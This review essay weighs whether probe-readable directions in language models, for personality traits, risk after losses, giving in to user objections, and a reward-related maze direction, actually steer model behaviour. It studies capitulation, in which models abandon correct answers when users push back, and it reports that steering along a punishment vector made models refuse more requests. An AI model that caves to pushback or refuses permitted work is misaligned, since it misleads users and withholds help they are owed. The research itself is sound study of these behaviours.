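Editing texts and watching a probe's score shows what the score responds to, but not whether the model uses what the probe reads. Several research teams have tested this with personality traits, and others with attitudes to risk and with giving in to a user who objects. They mostly report that a state is easy to read from the activations, but that intervening on it changes the model's answers less than expected, or not at all. They disagree about why, and some of the experiments can't distinguish a state the model doesn't use from an intervention that didn't work.

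### Sorting questionnaire items by trait

Most of the personality studies use the Big Five, which describes people by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality (also called neuroticism) and open-mindedness (also called openness). A standard questionnaire for measuring these traits, the Big Five Inventory 2 (BFI-2), has 60 short statements, each assigned to one trait. People rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5.

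Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, asked seven open models to name the trait each of these statements belongs to. At every layer, they trained linear probes on 59 of the 60 statements and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each statement. Probe accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network.

They then looked for individual neurons that respond to one trait. For each neuron in Llama 3 8B, they ranked the statements by how strongly the neuron responded and computed the ranking's average precision. At each statement of the target trait, this measure takes the share of statements so far in the ranking that belong to that trait, then averages those shares. If a trait had only two statements, ranked first and fourth, the average precision would be (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

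To intervene, the researchers took the 30% of neurons with the highest average precision for a target trait and set each to the 99th percentile of its values on that trait's statements. They could also suppress the neurons for the statement's true trait by setting each to the 1st percentile of its values on other statements. When they did both at layer 16, the probe predicted the target trait in over 80% of trials for some traits.

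The model's own answers were much harder to change. Intervening at layer 16 alone almost never made the model name the target trait. When Harada and Hamada chose the top 30% of neurons from the whole network, the success rate reached about 50% for the most responsive trait, extraversion. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead.

The 80% figure is a useful check that the intervention changed the activation as intended, but it is not evidence that the model relies on these neurons. The neurons at layer 16 add their output to the residual stream, and the probe reads the trait from that stream. The same 60 statements were used to select the neurons and train the probe. Pushing an activation towards the region where extraversion statements lie will therefore make the probe classify it as extraversion, whatever the later layers do.

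The shared statements cause another problem. Testing the probe on held-out statements makes its measured accuracy more reliable, but the neuron selection used all 60 statements, so the neurons may respond to the wording of particular items. An easy way to check would be to test the interventions on new statements about the same traits.

The task also limits what the study can show about personality. A psychology student can label a statement about loving parties as extraversion without being extraverted. Even if researchers could fully control which label the model chose, they would not know whether the model had become more outgoing.

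### Features that detect a trait without producing it

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for traits in how a model responds to situations, using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. For each trait, another model wrote 500 pairs of sentences with the same situation but different reactions. In one pair, the boss needs a project finished by the end of the day, and the narrator organises the work carefully in one sentence and procrastinates in the other. A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more sentences on one side of the pairs than on the other, and in at least a fifth of the sentences on one side.

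The team then steered the model with each candidate while it answered questions such as how it would behave when someone needs help. A panel of three psychologists judged 723 candidates and found that 138, about 19%, had a valid effect on the answers. A language model judging the same candidates accepted 286, only 103 of which the psychologists had also accepted. Automated screening would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent number of features that steer the model.

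One rejected feature was active in 88.4% of the conscientious reactions and 9.6% of the others, but the model answered that it would "remain calm and focused" at every steering strength from −1 to +1. Steering an extraversion feature with a similar contrast (93.4% against 25.8%) changed the answer from being "kind and respectful" to being "full of energy and enthusiasm". The activation rates were therefore of little use for predicting which feature would change the model's answer.

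Zhang and colleagues kept one feature per trait, then checked whether it still separated the two reactions after a language model had paraphrased the sentences. They also used it to steer the model on TRAIT, a benchmark in which users describe a situation and ask for advice. The trait score is the share of usable answers in which the model chooses an option typical of people high in the trait.

| Trait | Active in high / low reactions (of 500 each) | After paraphrasing | Trait score, steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
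|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

All five scores moved in the intended direction, though openness hardly changed. At least 94% of the answers stayed usable, so the model was still giving advice and not just producing emotional text.

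The paraphrase test is weaker evidence. The published example replaces "kindness and hope" with "compassion and optimism", so a feature that responds to words associated with kindness would pass. The agreeableness feature responds strongly to such words, including "gently" and "empathy". Barenholtz's averaged word vectors might also pass.

The conscientiousness feature also looks odd, because it almost always activates most strongly on the full stop. Both sentences in a pair have a full stop, but the feature is active in 347 conscientious reactions and only 31 of the others, so it can't simply be detecting full stops. It may respond to a summary of the sentence that the model has gathered at the end.

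For comparison, the team steered with a difference-of-means vector at the same layer. For neuroticism, this raised the trait score to 0.93, but only 14% of the answers were usable. The team sensibly takes this as a warning against reporting trait scores alone. The comparison of methods is uneven, because the team searched for SAE features that steer well but tested the difference-of-means vector at only one strength, in a layer chosen for the SAE features.

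### Which vectors steer personality best

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, searched over layers and strengths for every vector. They tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and compared six ways of extracting a vector. For each trait, they generated 500 first-person statements that express it, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and 500 that express its opposite.

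The researchers recorded activations when the model had just answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it, and also when the statement itself was the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself". They made five vectors from the Yes/No activations, four with linear probes and one with a difference of means. They made only a difference-of-means vector from the statements.

In a preliminary test, probes on the Yes/No activations classified held-out examples perfectly in every case, while probes on the statement activations did so in 0.6% of cases. But in steering tests where models wrote what they would do in a described situation, the vector from the statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons. None of the five vectors from the Yes/No activations had the strongest effect in more than 2.1%.

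The texts seem to matter much more here than the formula, since the difference of means did no better than the probes when computed from the Yes/No activations. Blas and colleagues think those activations mostly contain the meaning of "Yes" and "No". This would explain both results, because activations at "Yes" and "No" are easy to tell apart even if they contain little about how an agreeable person talks.

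The 89.5% probably overstates the winning method's advantage. To keep the search practical, the team scored answers with classifiers trained on the same statements that had produced the vectors, which favored answers resembling those statements. They acknowledge this bias and used GPT-5.1 as the scorer in the later comparison with prompting. In that comparison, the statement vectors beat a carefully written personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. When models instead chose from fixed options on a questionnaire, the statement vector won only 47.3% of comparisons.

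Adding the vector at every token of the answer worked better than adding it at every second token, and the effect generally peaked in the middle layers. Studies that steer at one layer and one token may therefore underestimate how strongly their directions can affect the model.

### Do traits move together as they do in people?

A theory of personality also predicts how traits relate to one another. People who score high on agreeableness tend to score high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism, and extraversion tends to accompany openness. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, these relations belong to each trait's nomological network. If a direction represents agreeableness, we might expect pushing along it to change conscientiousness too.

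Blas and colleagues steered one trait at a time and checked whether four such pairs moved together or in opposite directions, as human data predict. They did in 46% of cases, and no model showed the predicted pattern for all four pairs. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in 10 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as predicted, in only one. The criterion was strict, since a pair counted only if it showed the predicted pattern whichever trait was steered, both up and down.

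They suggest that the mismatch may reflect a gap between the models' representations and human psychology. But the human correlations describe differences between people, and don't imply that making one person more agreeable would make them more conscientious. The prediction makes more sense if the model treats the steering as evidence about the kind of person it is portraying, and fills in the rest of the personality from what it has learned about people.

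Zhang and colleagues tried a looser version with a benchmark of social skills. Steering towards conscientiousness raised accuracy on responsibility management from 57% to 62%, and steering towards extraversion raised expressive skill but lowered detail management. They consider these profiles consistent with research on people, but they interpreted them after seeing the results, and some fit only on a generous reading, such as the increase in social warmth under neuroticism. Some of the tests also appear to be very small. The accuracies for artistic skill under extraversion steering are 46.15%, 61.54% and 76.92%, which are 6, 8 and 10 out of 13.

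*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) made the prediction quantitative. It used the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires on topics including empathy, mood, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. The questionnaires have 16 subscales, which gives 120 pairwise correlations to compare with a model.

Their steering test works as follows:

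1. For each subscale, fit a regression that predicts students' scores from the model's activations, and use its weights as a direction.
2. Steer along the direction for one subscale and measure how much the model's expected answers change on the items of every other subscale.
3. From each entry in the resulting 16 × 16 table, subtract its row average and its column average, and add back the overall average. This removes the effect of a direction that raises all answers, or of items whose answers are easy to raise.
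4. Correlate the table with the human correlations, and shuffle the subscale labels 10,000 times to see how often chance does as well.

In one run on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the correlation was 0.28 (p = 0.009). Steering one subscale therefore tended to move the subscales that correlate with it in people, but the human pattern accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the table.

A run with differently extracted directions gave 0.14 (p = 0.216). To extract them, the team prompted the model with questionnaires in which one subscale's answers were all at the maximum or all at the minimum and the rest were random, then took the difference of means. This run covered only 9 subscales, or 36 pairs, which makes a modest relation harder to detect. The two results don't contradict each other.

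But the second run is the better test. The directions in the first run came from students' scores. If loneliness and low life satisfaction go together in the students, regressions for the two will have related weights, so the directions will contain some of the human pattern before any steering. Directions from the artificial questionnaires don't have this problem, and with them the effect was not distinguishable from chance. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory. They added each direction at only one token and have not systematically varied the layer or the range of strengths.

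The arrangement of the artificial-questionnaire directions gives better evidence. In Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, the cosine similarities between the directions correlated 0.66 with the human correlations, or 0.51 at a layer fixed by rule instead of chosen for the best match. Controlling for similarity in the items' wording hardly changed the results across the models. Models whose directions matched the human pattern more closely also tended to give answers with stronger relations between subscales (r = 0.68 across 14 models), with little change after controlling for model size. But this link was clear only among the seven instruction-tuned models (r = 0.90, against 0.17 among the other seven). Qwen 14B without instruction tuning had a match of only 0.13, yet its answers still had strongly human-like relations between subscales. A close match doesn't seem necessary for steering either, since Qwen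 3B Instruct had almost no match (0.03) but was among the models with the strongest steering results.

### Do small models know more than they answer?

Hsu and colleagues also compared a probe's readings with the model's answers. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model answer the other questionnaires as that student. They did this for every student and calculated the correlations between subscales. The slope of these correlations against the human ones shows how strong they are by comparison. For example, if every correlation in the model's answers is 1.5 times the human one, the slope is 1.5.

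Across nine models, the slopes for the answers ranged from 0.52 to 1.53 and were lowest in the smallest models. A probe on the activation just before the answer gave slopes from 1.38 to 1.77. For Qwen 0.5B Instruct, the slope was 1.47 for the probe and 0.52 for the answers. Even this tiny model seems to represent strong relations between the traits but fail to use them when it answers. Hsu and colleagues call the difference between the two slopes "readout attenuation".

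They also tested whether the probe itself could create the high slopes. They simulated students with the human correlations and no exaggeration, turned their scores into artificial activations with added noise, and ran the same probe. The slopes came out between 1.03 and 1.56, rising with the noise. The nine models' slopes exceeded the estimated slopes from this inflation alone by between −0.09 and 0.66. In Qwen 3B Instruct, the inflation could explain all of the exaggeration. The estimates are rough because the team had to infer each model's noise level from a different analysis.

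The probe has another advantage that the simulation doesn't account for. It is trained on real students' answers to the target items, using activations from prompts that contain the same students' answers to another questionnaire. A regression could learn from these data that lonely students tend to be dissatisfied, even if the language model doesn't link the two. As with the control tasks, the question is whether the probe found the relation in the model or learned it from the training data. Fitting the same regression to the questionnaire answers instead of the activations would show how much the activations add.

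In their ICML abstract, Hsu and colleagues wrote that differences in output "primarily reflect how these representations are read out". They dropped this claim in the November version, where they say the results do not identify a causal path from the directions to the answers. The evidence supports the more cautious wording.

### Open and settled losses

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studies a state that should affect one specific behaviour. The economist Alex Imas reported in 2016 that people take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still win back, and less after a realized loss, when the money has changed hands. This is called the realization effect.

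Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differ in whether a gain or loss is settled or still open. They used 756 pairs to compute the difference in mean activations between the two versions at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On another 756 pairs, the settled version had the higher reading on this measure 91.1% of the time. The figure was 80.6% on the casino and investment prompts they used to test behaviour.

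They then steered the model towards "open" or "settled" while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero at every strength. At a strength of 50, the average wager rose by 12 francs when they steered towards "open" and by 7 when they steered towards "settled". If the direction controlled risk-taking, the two should have had opposite effects.

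Walsh and Barkett conclude that the model represents the status of the outcome without using it to choose a wager. A simpler possibility is that the model has no realization effect to control, in which case there is no reason to expect its wagers to change with the status of a loss. When the researchers gave similar scenarios to 25 models without steering, larger realized losses led to higher wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. In Gemma, a larger difference in readings within a pair did not go with a larger difference in wagers (r = 0.07).

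It is also uncertain whether the steering worked at all. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as realized or paper. Steering one way raised the share of "realized" answers from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. These shifts fit the expected pattern, but they are small given that steering along this direction should change the labels almost by definition. The check also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

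*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applies a stricter standard to its own steering experiment. Its authors decided in advance to interpret the main result only if steering could change the model's answer in a case where it obviously should. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the main result uninterpretable instead of reporting that the model ignores the information. Walsh and Barkett's check didn't fail so completely, but it leaves their null result open to the same objection.

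Weak steering could still be the explanation. They argue that it can't be, because steering the other way should then at least have reversed the effect, but a push too weak to matter in one direction will usually be too weak in the other. The range of strengths may have been modest. If their readings use the same scale as the steering, a strength of 100 is less than the average gap of 137 between open and settled versions of the betting prompts.

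### Giving in when a user objects

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies giving in, which models certainly do. The researchers asked eight models trivia questions and objected to their answers with messages such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A flip is a switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

They calculated the direction as the average activation before the model changed its answer minus the average before it kept its answer. They used only questions that had produced both outcomes, so that the direction wouldn't just separate hard questions from easy ones. They then tested it on held-out questions, having decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. Only the three largest models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, reached that threshold.

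They removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted flips on new questions:

| Model | AUROC of direction | Flips before removal | Change after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing a direction had a detectable effect only for the highest-scoring one, where it prevented about a quarter of the flips. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether the model depends on its direction. They point out that the direction in the smallest model predicted flips better than chance, so a paper using statistical significance as its only test would have reported it as a discovery.

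Three models are weak evidence for such a rule. They differ in size, and one comes from another developer, so something other than the score could explain the pattern. The interval for the smallest model also includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction could have as large an effect as the one in Qwen 7B. Llama's interval rules out an effect of that size, but its score of 0.710 comes from 84 questions and has no published margin of error. The team reached its spending limit before it could add a fourth model, Qwen 14B, which scored 0.720.

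The effect in Qwen 7B needs a further control. To check that removing the direction doesn't just disturb the model in general, the team relied on the direction from Qwen 1.5B, which is a different network. Removing random directions from Qwen 7B itself would be a better comparison. The team also hasn't steered along the direction, which can give a different result from removing it.

The direction could partly encode the wording of the objection. Each question appeared once with each kind of objection, such as a plain doubt, an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In a later check, the team computed a separate direction for each kind of objection, and these were all broadly similar. The original direction is therefore unlikely to detect only wording.

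### Why control falls short of reading

One explanation for the gap, supported by the personality studies, is that researchers intervene at the wrong layer or token. Harada and Hamada barely changed the model's answers when they intervened at one layer, but changed them substantially when they intervened across the whole network. Blas and colleagues got stronger effects from intervening on more tokens and in middle layers. The conscientiousness feature that failed for Zhang and colleagues came from layer 23 of 32, while the five features they kept came from layers 6 to 13. Poor placement could also explain the weak steering results of Hsu and colleagues and of Walsh and Barkett, who intervened in one place. It explains capitulation in Llama less well, because removal covered every layer.

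Another possible explanation is that the direction is too weak. A direction that barely predicts a behaviour is probably a poor estimate of whatever the model uses, so removing it would leave most of what the model uses in place. The capitulation results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. But even the Yes/No probes, which classified perfectly, steered badly, because an activation can be easy to classify for a reason that has little to do with the behaviour.

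The remaining explanation is that the model doesn't use the information for the output in question. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested this within a single model, Gemma 2 9B, so differences between models can't explain their result. They took a probe that detects whether statements are true and divided the SAE features that contribute to it into those the model also uses for its answers and those only the probe uses. Removing features that the model also uses changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally many that only the probe uses changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12%.

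Pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction can therefore partly change something the model uses, while the rest of the push mainly changes the probe's own reading. This fits Harada and Hamada's result, in which the probe's reading moved easily but the model's answers did not. A model that doesn't use one direction may still use the information, since a better-chosen direction for the same concept might change the answers.

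Steering can also fail on a direction that the model uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a medical case in which steering did not correct the model's errors, yet erasing the readable information reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points. The paper suggests that the information is entangled with the computation for the task, so a fixed push meant to change the information also disturbs the computation.

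For personality, misplaced interventions and badly chosen texts probably explain much of the gap, because steering improved considerably when researchers chose both more carefully. The realization study may not show a gap at all, since the models lacked the human pattern. Capitulation is the least settled case. A fairly simple experiment would be to extract the direction from fewer and fewer questions in the same model, Qwen 7B, so that its score falls from 0.778 towards 0.63. If removing these weaker directions prevented fewer flips, a weak direction would be enough to explain the null results in the other models.

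## Good and bad outcomes in a maze: four tests of one direction

The studies of personality and capitulation each tested part of a claim, such as whether a trait can be read or whether removing a direction changes behaviour. Li and colleagues applied all four kinds of validity evidence (convergent, discriminant, nomological and causal) to a single direction, which separates good outcomes from bad ones in a maze that the model plays through text. Unlike a story about grief, the maze has rules that set exactly how many points each outcome is worth, and it lets researchers change how the model gets information about an outcome without changing the outcome itself.

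### The functional welfare axis

A claim about reinforcement learning (RL) prompted these tests. RL trains a model by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov studied how RL changes a model's activations when the rewards have no emotional meaning in *How's it going?* (2026). They built mazes out of emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral. In one version, reaching a ruler earns points, reaching a rolodex loses points, and receipts make up the ordinary path. After training, they computed a reward vector and a punishment vector. Each is the average activation for moves onto the corresponding kind of tile minus the average for moves onto the other two kinds.

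The vectors also affected how models behaved on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly abandon their lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. In an online summary of *How's it going?*, Han adds that on maths and general-knowledge questions, readings along the reward vector were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even when the model was equally confident in both. The results held when the team swapped which emoji earned points. Steering also worked on models that had no maze training.

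Han and colleagues conclude that RL uses a direction the model already had. They call it a functional welfare axis and interpret it as the model's estimate of its own success or failure in reaching its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

Part of their evidence is that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, but some of this follows from the method. Each vector is the average activation for one kind of tile minus the average for the other two. If the three averages were equally far apart, the vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 even without any representation of good or bad. Han reports a check that subtracts only the neutral tile's average. Equally distant averages would then give +0.5, yet the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

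David Africa repeated the training in *functional-wellbeing* and found late-layer cosines of −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, −0.54 in Qwen3-4B and +0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B, which had not mastered the maze. The Qwen3-14B result is about as strong as the original, but the Qwen3-4B result is close to the baseline that three unrelated kinds of tile would produce.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) describe a direction in Qwen3-8B whose effects resemble those of the functional welfare axis, but they interpret it as expected success at the task. They had the model read conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1. Their direction is the average activation just after the assistant satisfies a rule it has worked out, minus the average just before. Steering one way along it made the model backtrack less and state more confidence in its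 maths answers, and steering the other way did the reverse. By Han and colleagues' definition, functional welfare and expected success may even be the same thing, in which case "welfare" would be a misleadingly rich name for it.

### A wind that the model cannot avoid

Li and colleagues tested the more specific interpretation that such a direction measures the valence of what has just happened. In their game, the model makes 15 moves on an 11 × 11 grid. Each turn, it receives its location and the neighbouring tiles, and answers N, E, S or W. Under the instructions, an ice-cream emoji adds 15 points and a cupcake emoji subtracts 15. At a set turn, a wind carries the model onto one of these tiles, whatever it does.

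Each maze comes in announced and unannounced versions. In the announced version, a message tells the model, three turns ahead, which emoji the wind will carry it to. The unannounced version has the same wind and random draws but no message, so the announcement changes what information the model has but not what will happen to it.

After the wind blows, the game always reports where the model has landed. In some versions it also reports the change in score, either as a signed number or as a sentence saying that the wind added or subtracted fifteen points. To check that the models understood both kinds of score report, the team asked them whether the wind had raised or lowered the score, and every model answered correctly every time.

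The main model was Qwen3-4B, and the others were Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-oss-20B. For the tests with score reports, the team fitted a difference-of-means direction between good and bad outcomes on 100 mazes and tested it on 200 others. They fixed the layer for each model. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on Han and colleagues' maze and repeated the tests on that copy.

### The same outcome in numbers and in words

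The convergent test changes only the wording of the score report. If the direction represents a good outcome rather than a plus sign, it should work equally well when the game reports the result in a sentence. Li and colleagues fitted the direction on unannounced games that reported scores as numbers, then tested it on unannounced games that reported them in sentences.

In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.670 with numbers and 0.648 with sentences. Since 0.5 is guessing, the share of the discrimination that carries over is

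(0.648 − 0.5) / (0.670 − 0.5) = 0.148 / 0.170 ≈ 0.87

Li and colleagues call this share the retained excess, and it was at least 0.87 in every model. Changing which emoji stood for which score reduced the excess only slightly in most models, but the direction in Gemma kept only about 0.4 of it. The direction therefore doesn't depend on a particular symbol or format, at least outside Gemma.

Transfer in the other direction, from sentences to numbers, was less complete, at 0.69 in Qwen3-4B and 0.37 in Gemma. Gemma's results are hard to interpret because its AUROC with numbers was only 0.579, and the retained excess is unstable when the starting AUROC is near chance. Its retained excess from numbers to sentences was 1.61, which is so far above 1 mostly because of this instability.

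The initial separation between good and bad outcomes is modest in the Qwen models too. Immediately after a message stating whether its score had gone up, Qwen3-4B could always report the change correctly, yet this direction ranked a good outcome above a bad one only 67% of the time. In GPT-oss-20B, it did so 94% of the time. Most of the information about the outcome in the smaller models must therefore lie outside this direction at this layer.

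### The same outcome reached through a different history

The discriminant test changes whether the wind was announced but holds constant the score report and the outcome, a gain or loss of 15 points. If the direction measures the valence of the outcome, the reading along it after the wind should be the same with or without the announcement.

The first two columns of AUROCs below use a direction fitted on announced games, and the last column uses one fitted on unannounced games. All the AUROCs are for games with the numeric score report.

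| Model | Announced direction, announced games | Announced direction, unannounced games | Retained excess | Unannounced direction, unannounced games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.830 | 0.580 | 0.24 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.598 | 0.30 | 0.692 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.751 | 0.584 | 0.34 | 0.579 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.886 | 0.711 | 0.55 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.890 | 0.654 | 0.40 | 0.693 |

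The direction lost between 45% and 76% of its discrimination between good and bad outcomes when the announcement was missing. Li and colleagues conclude that its measure of an outcome depends partly on how the model learned of it. If someone used such a direction to monitor models' welfare, two models with the same outcome could get different readings just because only one had been warned.

The retained excess combines two effects, though. The two kinds of game need different directions, and unannounced outcomes are harder to read in most of these models even with their own direction. In Qwen3-4B, the best the method achieved on unannounced games was 0.670, so the announced direction kept 0.080 of an attainable excess of 0.170, or 47%. The same calculation gives 51% for Qwen3-8B, 48% for GPT-oss-20B and 80% for Qwen3-4B after maze training. In Gemma, nothing is lost. Both effects are forms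 of history dependence, and a pure measure of the outcome should show neither. But only the first means that the model represents the same outcome along a different direction, and that effect is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

Another measurement supports a real but partial difference between announced and unannounced games. Li and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each in Qwen3-4B, using the version that reports only the landing place. The cosine between the two directions, corrected for noise, was 0.94 in early layers, 0.75 at the layer they used and 0.64 in later ones. The representations of the two histories therefore become less similar in later layers, although one might have expected them to converge on a common "good" or "bad".

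### Swapping one sentence in the transcript

To find out which part of the history was responsible, the team edited transcripts of announced games. They swapped a single sentence between paired games, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. In some replays they swapped the announcements, and in others they swapped the reports of where the wind had put the model. They left all the moves and other messages unchanged.

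They measured the effect as a flipped fraction, 1 − (gap after the edit / gap before). The gap is the average reading for good outcomes minus the average for bad ones. A flipped fraction of 0 means the edit left the gap unchanged, 1 means it closed the gap, and 2 means it reversed the gap at its original size. In one pair, exchanging the announcements changed the gap from 16.51 to −5.09, while exchanging the landing reports instead changed it to 14.92.

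Across all the mazes, exchanging the announcements gave a flipped fraction of 1.09 one turn after the wind, and exchanging the landing reports gave 0.18. The announcements still had the larger effect six turns after the wind (0.60 against 0.04). Li and colleagues describe the 1.09 as a reversal, but its 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 1.21, which includes 1, the value at which the gap disappears. The edit clearly erased the average difference between good and bad, but it is less certain that the edit reversed it.

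The result also has a simpler explanation than history dependence, which is that the direction may just measure the outcome the model *believes* it got. These replays used the version of the game without a score report, and the landing report contains only a coordinate, so the announcement was the only sentence that stated outright whether the model would land on ice cream or a cupcake. Even a perfect measure of the believed outcome would therefore respond to the edit in the same way. The swaps show where the model gets its information, but the evidence that history matters once the outcome is known comes from the games with score reports. Exchanging the announcements in those games would combine the strengths of both experiments.

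### Before the wind, and the points still to come

A theory of value also predicts what should happen before the outcome. In reinforcement learning, a reward r that is d steps away is usually worth γ^d × r now, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.95, a tile worth 15 points is worth about 12.9 three steps ahead and 14.25 one step ahead. The gap between readings for good and bad outcomes should therefore appear at the announcement and widen as the wind approaches.

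Li and colleagues fitted the direction on turns after the wind and measured it on the turns before. In Qwen3-4B, the direction separated good games from bad ones as soon as the announcement arrived, and the AUROC then stayed flat. However, the gap between the two groups grew by 0.15 standard deviations over the three turns, and a curve with γ = 0.95 fitted the gap better than a constant step. These results are compatible because AUROC measures ranking, which can change little as two groups move further apart.

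The gap also grew in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, by 0.41 and 0.12 standard deviations in games with the numeric report. In Gemma it shrank by 0.67, which was the largest change and the opposite of what the theory predicts. In Qwen3-4B, when the announcement came six turns ahead, the AUROC fell by about 0.10 before the wind arrived. That looks more like fading memory of the announcement than growing anticipation of the wind.

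A second prediction is that the direction helps predict the model's remaining return, the points it can still expect to collect before the game ends. The team computed this return from the rules of the maze. They then predicted it from the model's position and progress, the turn, and how surprising events had been, and measured how much adding the direction improved the prediction. They decided in advance that the direction should account for at least 10% of the variation explained in new mazes.

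In Qwen3-4B the direction explained 3.3% of the variation in remaining return, and in the other three models even less. A prediction from the full activation explained 39%, so the activation contained information about remaining return that the direction mostly lacked. This counts against interpreting the direction as an estimate of how well things are going, because such an estimate should include what is still to come.

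After maze training, the direction's share of the explained variation in remaining return rose from 3.3% to 37.6%, making it one of the better predictors of future reward. The total was fairly small, because all the predictors together explained 26% of the variation, and the direction accounted for 9.8 of those 26 percentage points. The increase is still large, and the share rose almost as much with the numeric score report, from 3.7% to 30.1%.

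That comparison comes from one training run. It used Han and colleagues' released code and reproduced the geometry of their vectors almost exactly. A second run used the settings printed in their appendix, with smaller batches. The model learned the maze less well, and the share reached only 8.8%, below the 10% threshold. Perhaps the direction becomes tied to future reward only once the model plays well, but two runs with different settings aren't enough to establish that.

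### Steering changes moves that removal leaves alone

In the causal tests, the team first measured how far an announcement of a bad outcome moves Qwen3-4B's activation along the direction. They then added the same displacement to the activation in games without an announcement. This avoids unnaturally large steering displacements, which complicate the experiments on Claude's preferences.

Adding the displacement changed 3.8% of the model's moves. Pushes of the same size along eight directions at right angles to it each changed 1% or less. At six times the natural size, pushes along the original direction changed about half of all moves, while pushes along random directions changed 3% to 4%. By the usual standard, this is a successful steering experiment with a good control.

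But the real announcement has a much larger effect. A bad announcement changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and a good one changed about 24%. So moving the activation along this direction as far as a bad announcement moves it reproduces less than a tenth of that announcement's effect.

Removal gave an even clearer result. Deleting the direction at the chosen layer hardly reduced the model's response to whether the news was good or bad. Without any intervention, the model moved differently in announced good and bad games on 31.3% of turns before the wind. The figure was 30.3% after the team deleted the direction and 31.4% after they deleted a random one. The deletion was strong enough to affect behavior, since it changed 8.2% of individual moves, compared with about 0.5% for a random direction.

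So the direction can change the model's moves, but the model hardly needs it, at this layer, to react to an announcement. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 for good outcomes and −1 for bad ones, but no later layer uses it. Another number is always 0 in ordinary text, but later layers would react if it changed. A direction that points equally along both will distinguish good outcomes from bad ones perfectly because of the first number, and steer the model because of the second, which the paper calls dormant.

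*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) includes an example of a real model choosing between two names to complete a sentence. Replacing the activation along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by only 8%. Because the direction's effect is much larger than that of the whole output containing it, it can't be a measure of what the layer normally contributes.

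Nobody has shown that the maze direction works through a dormant pathway. A more ordinary possibility is that the team deleted the information at only one layer and one token, and later layers recovered it from the announcement, which was still in the conversation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) addresses part of this problem in a study of a different behaviour, which it calls derailing. It removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can otherwise restore it. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

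Li and colleagues partly did this by removing outcome directions at three layers. This time they measured the model's probabilities for the four possible moves. The distance between the probabilities in good and bad games fell by 1.8% in Qwen3-4B and by 19.3% in the copy trained on the maze. Training therefore seems to have made the model depend more on the direction, although about four-fifths of the announcement's effect remained in the trained copy.

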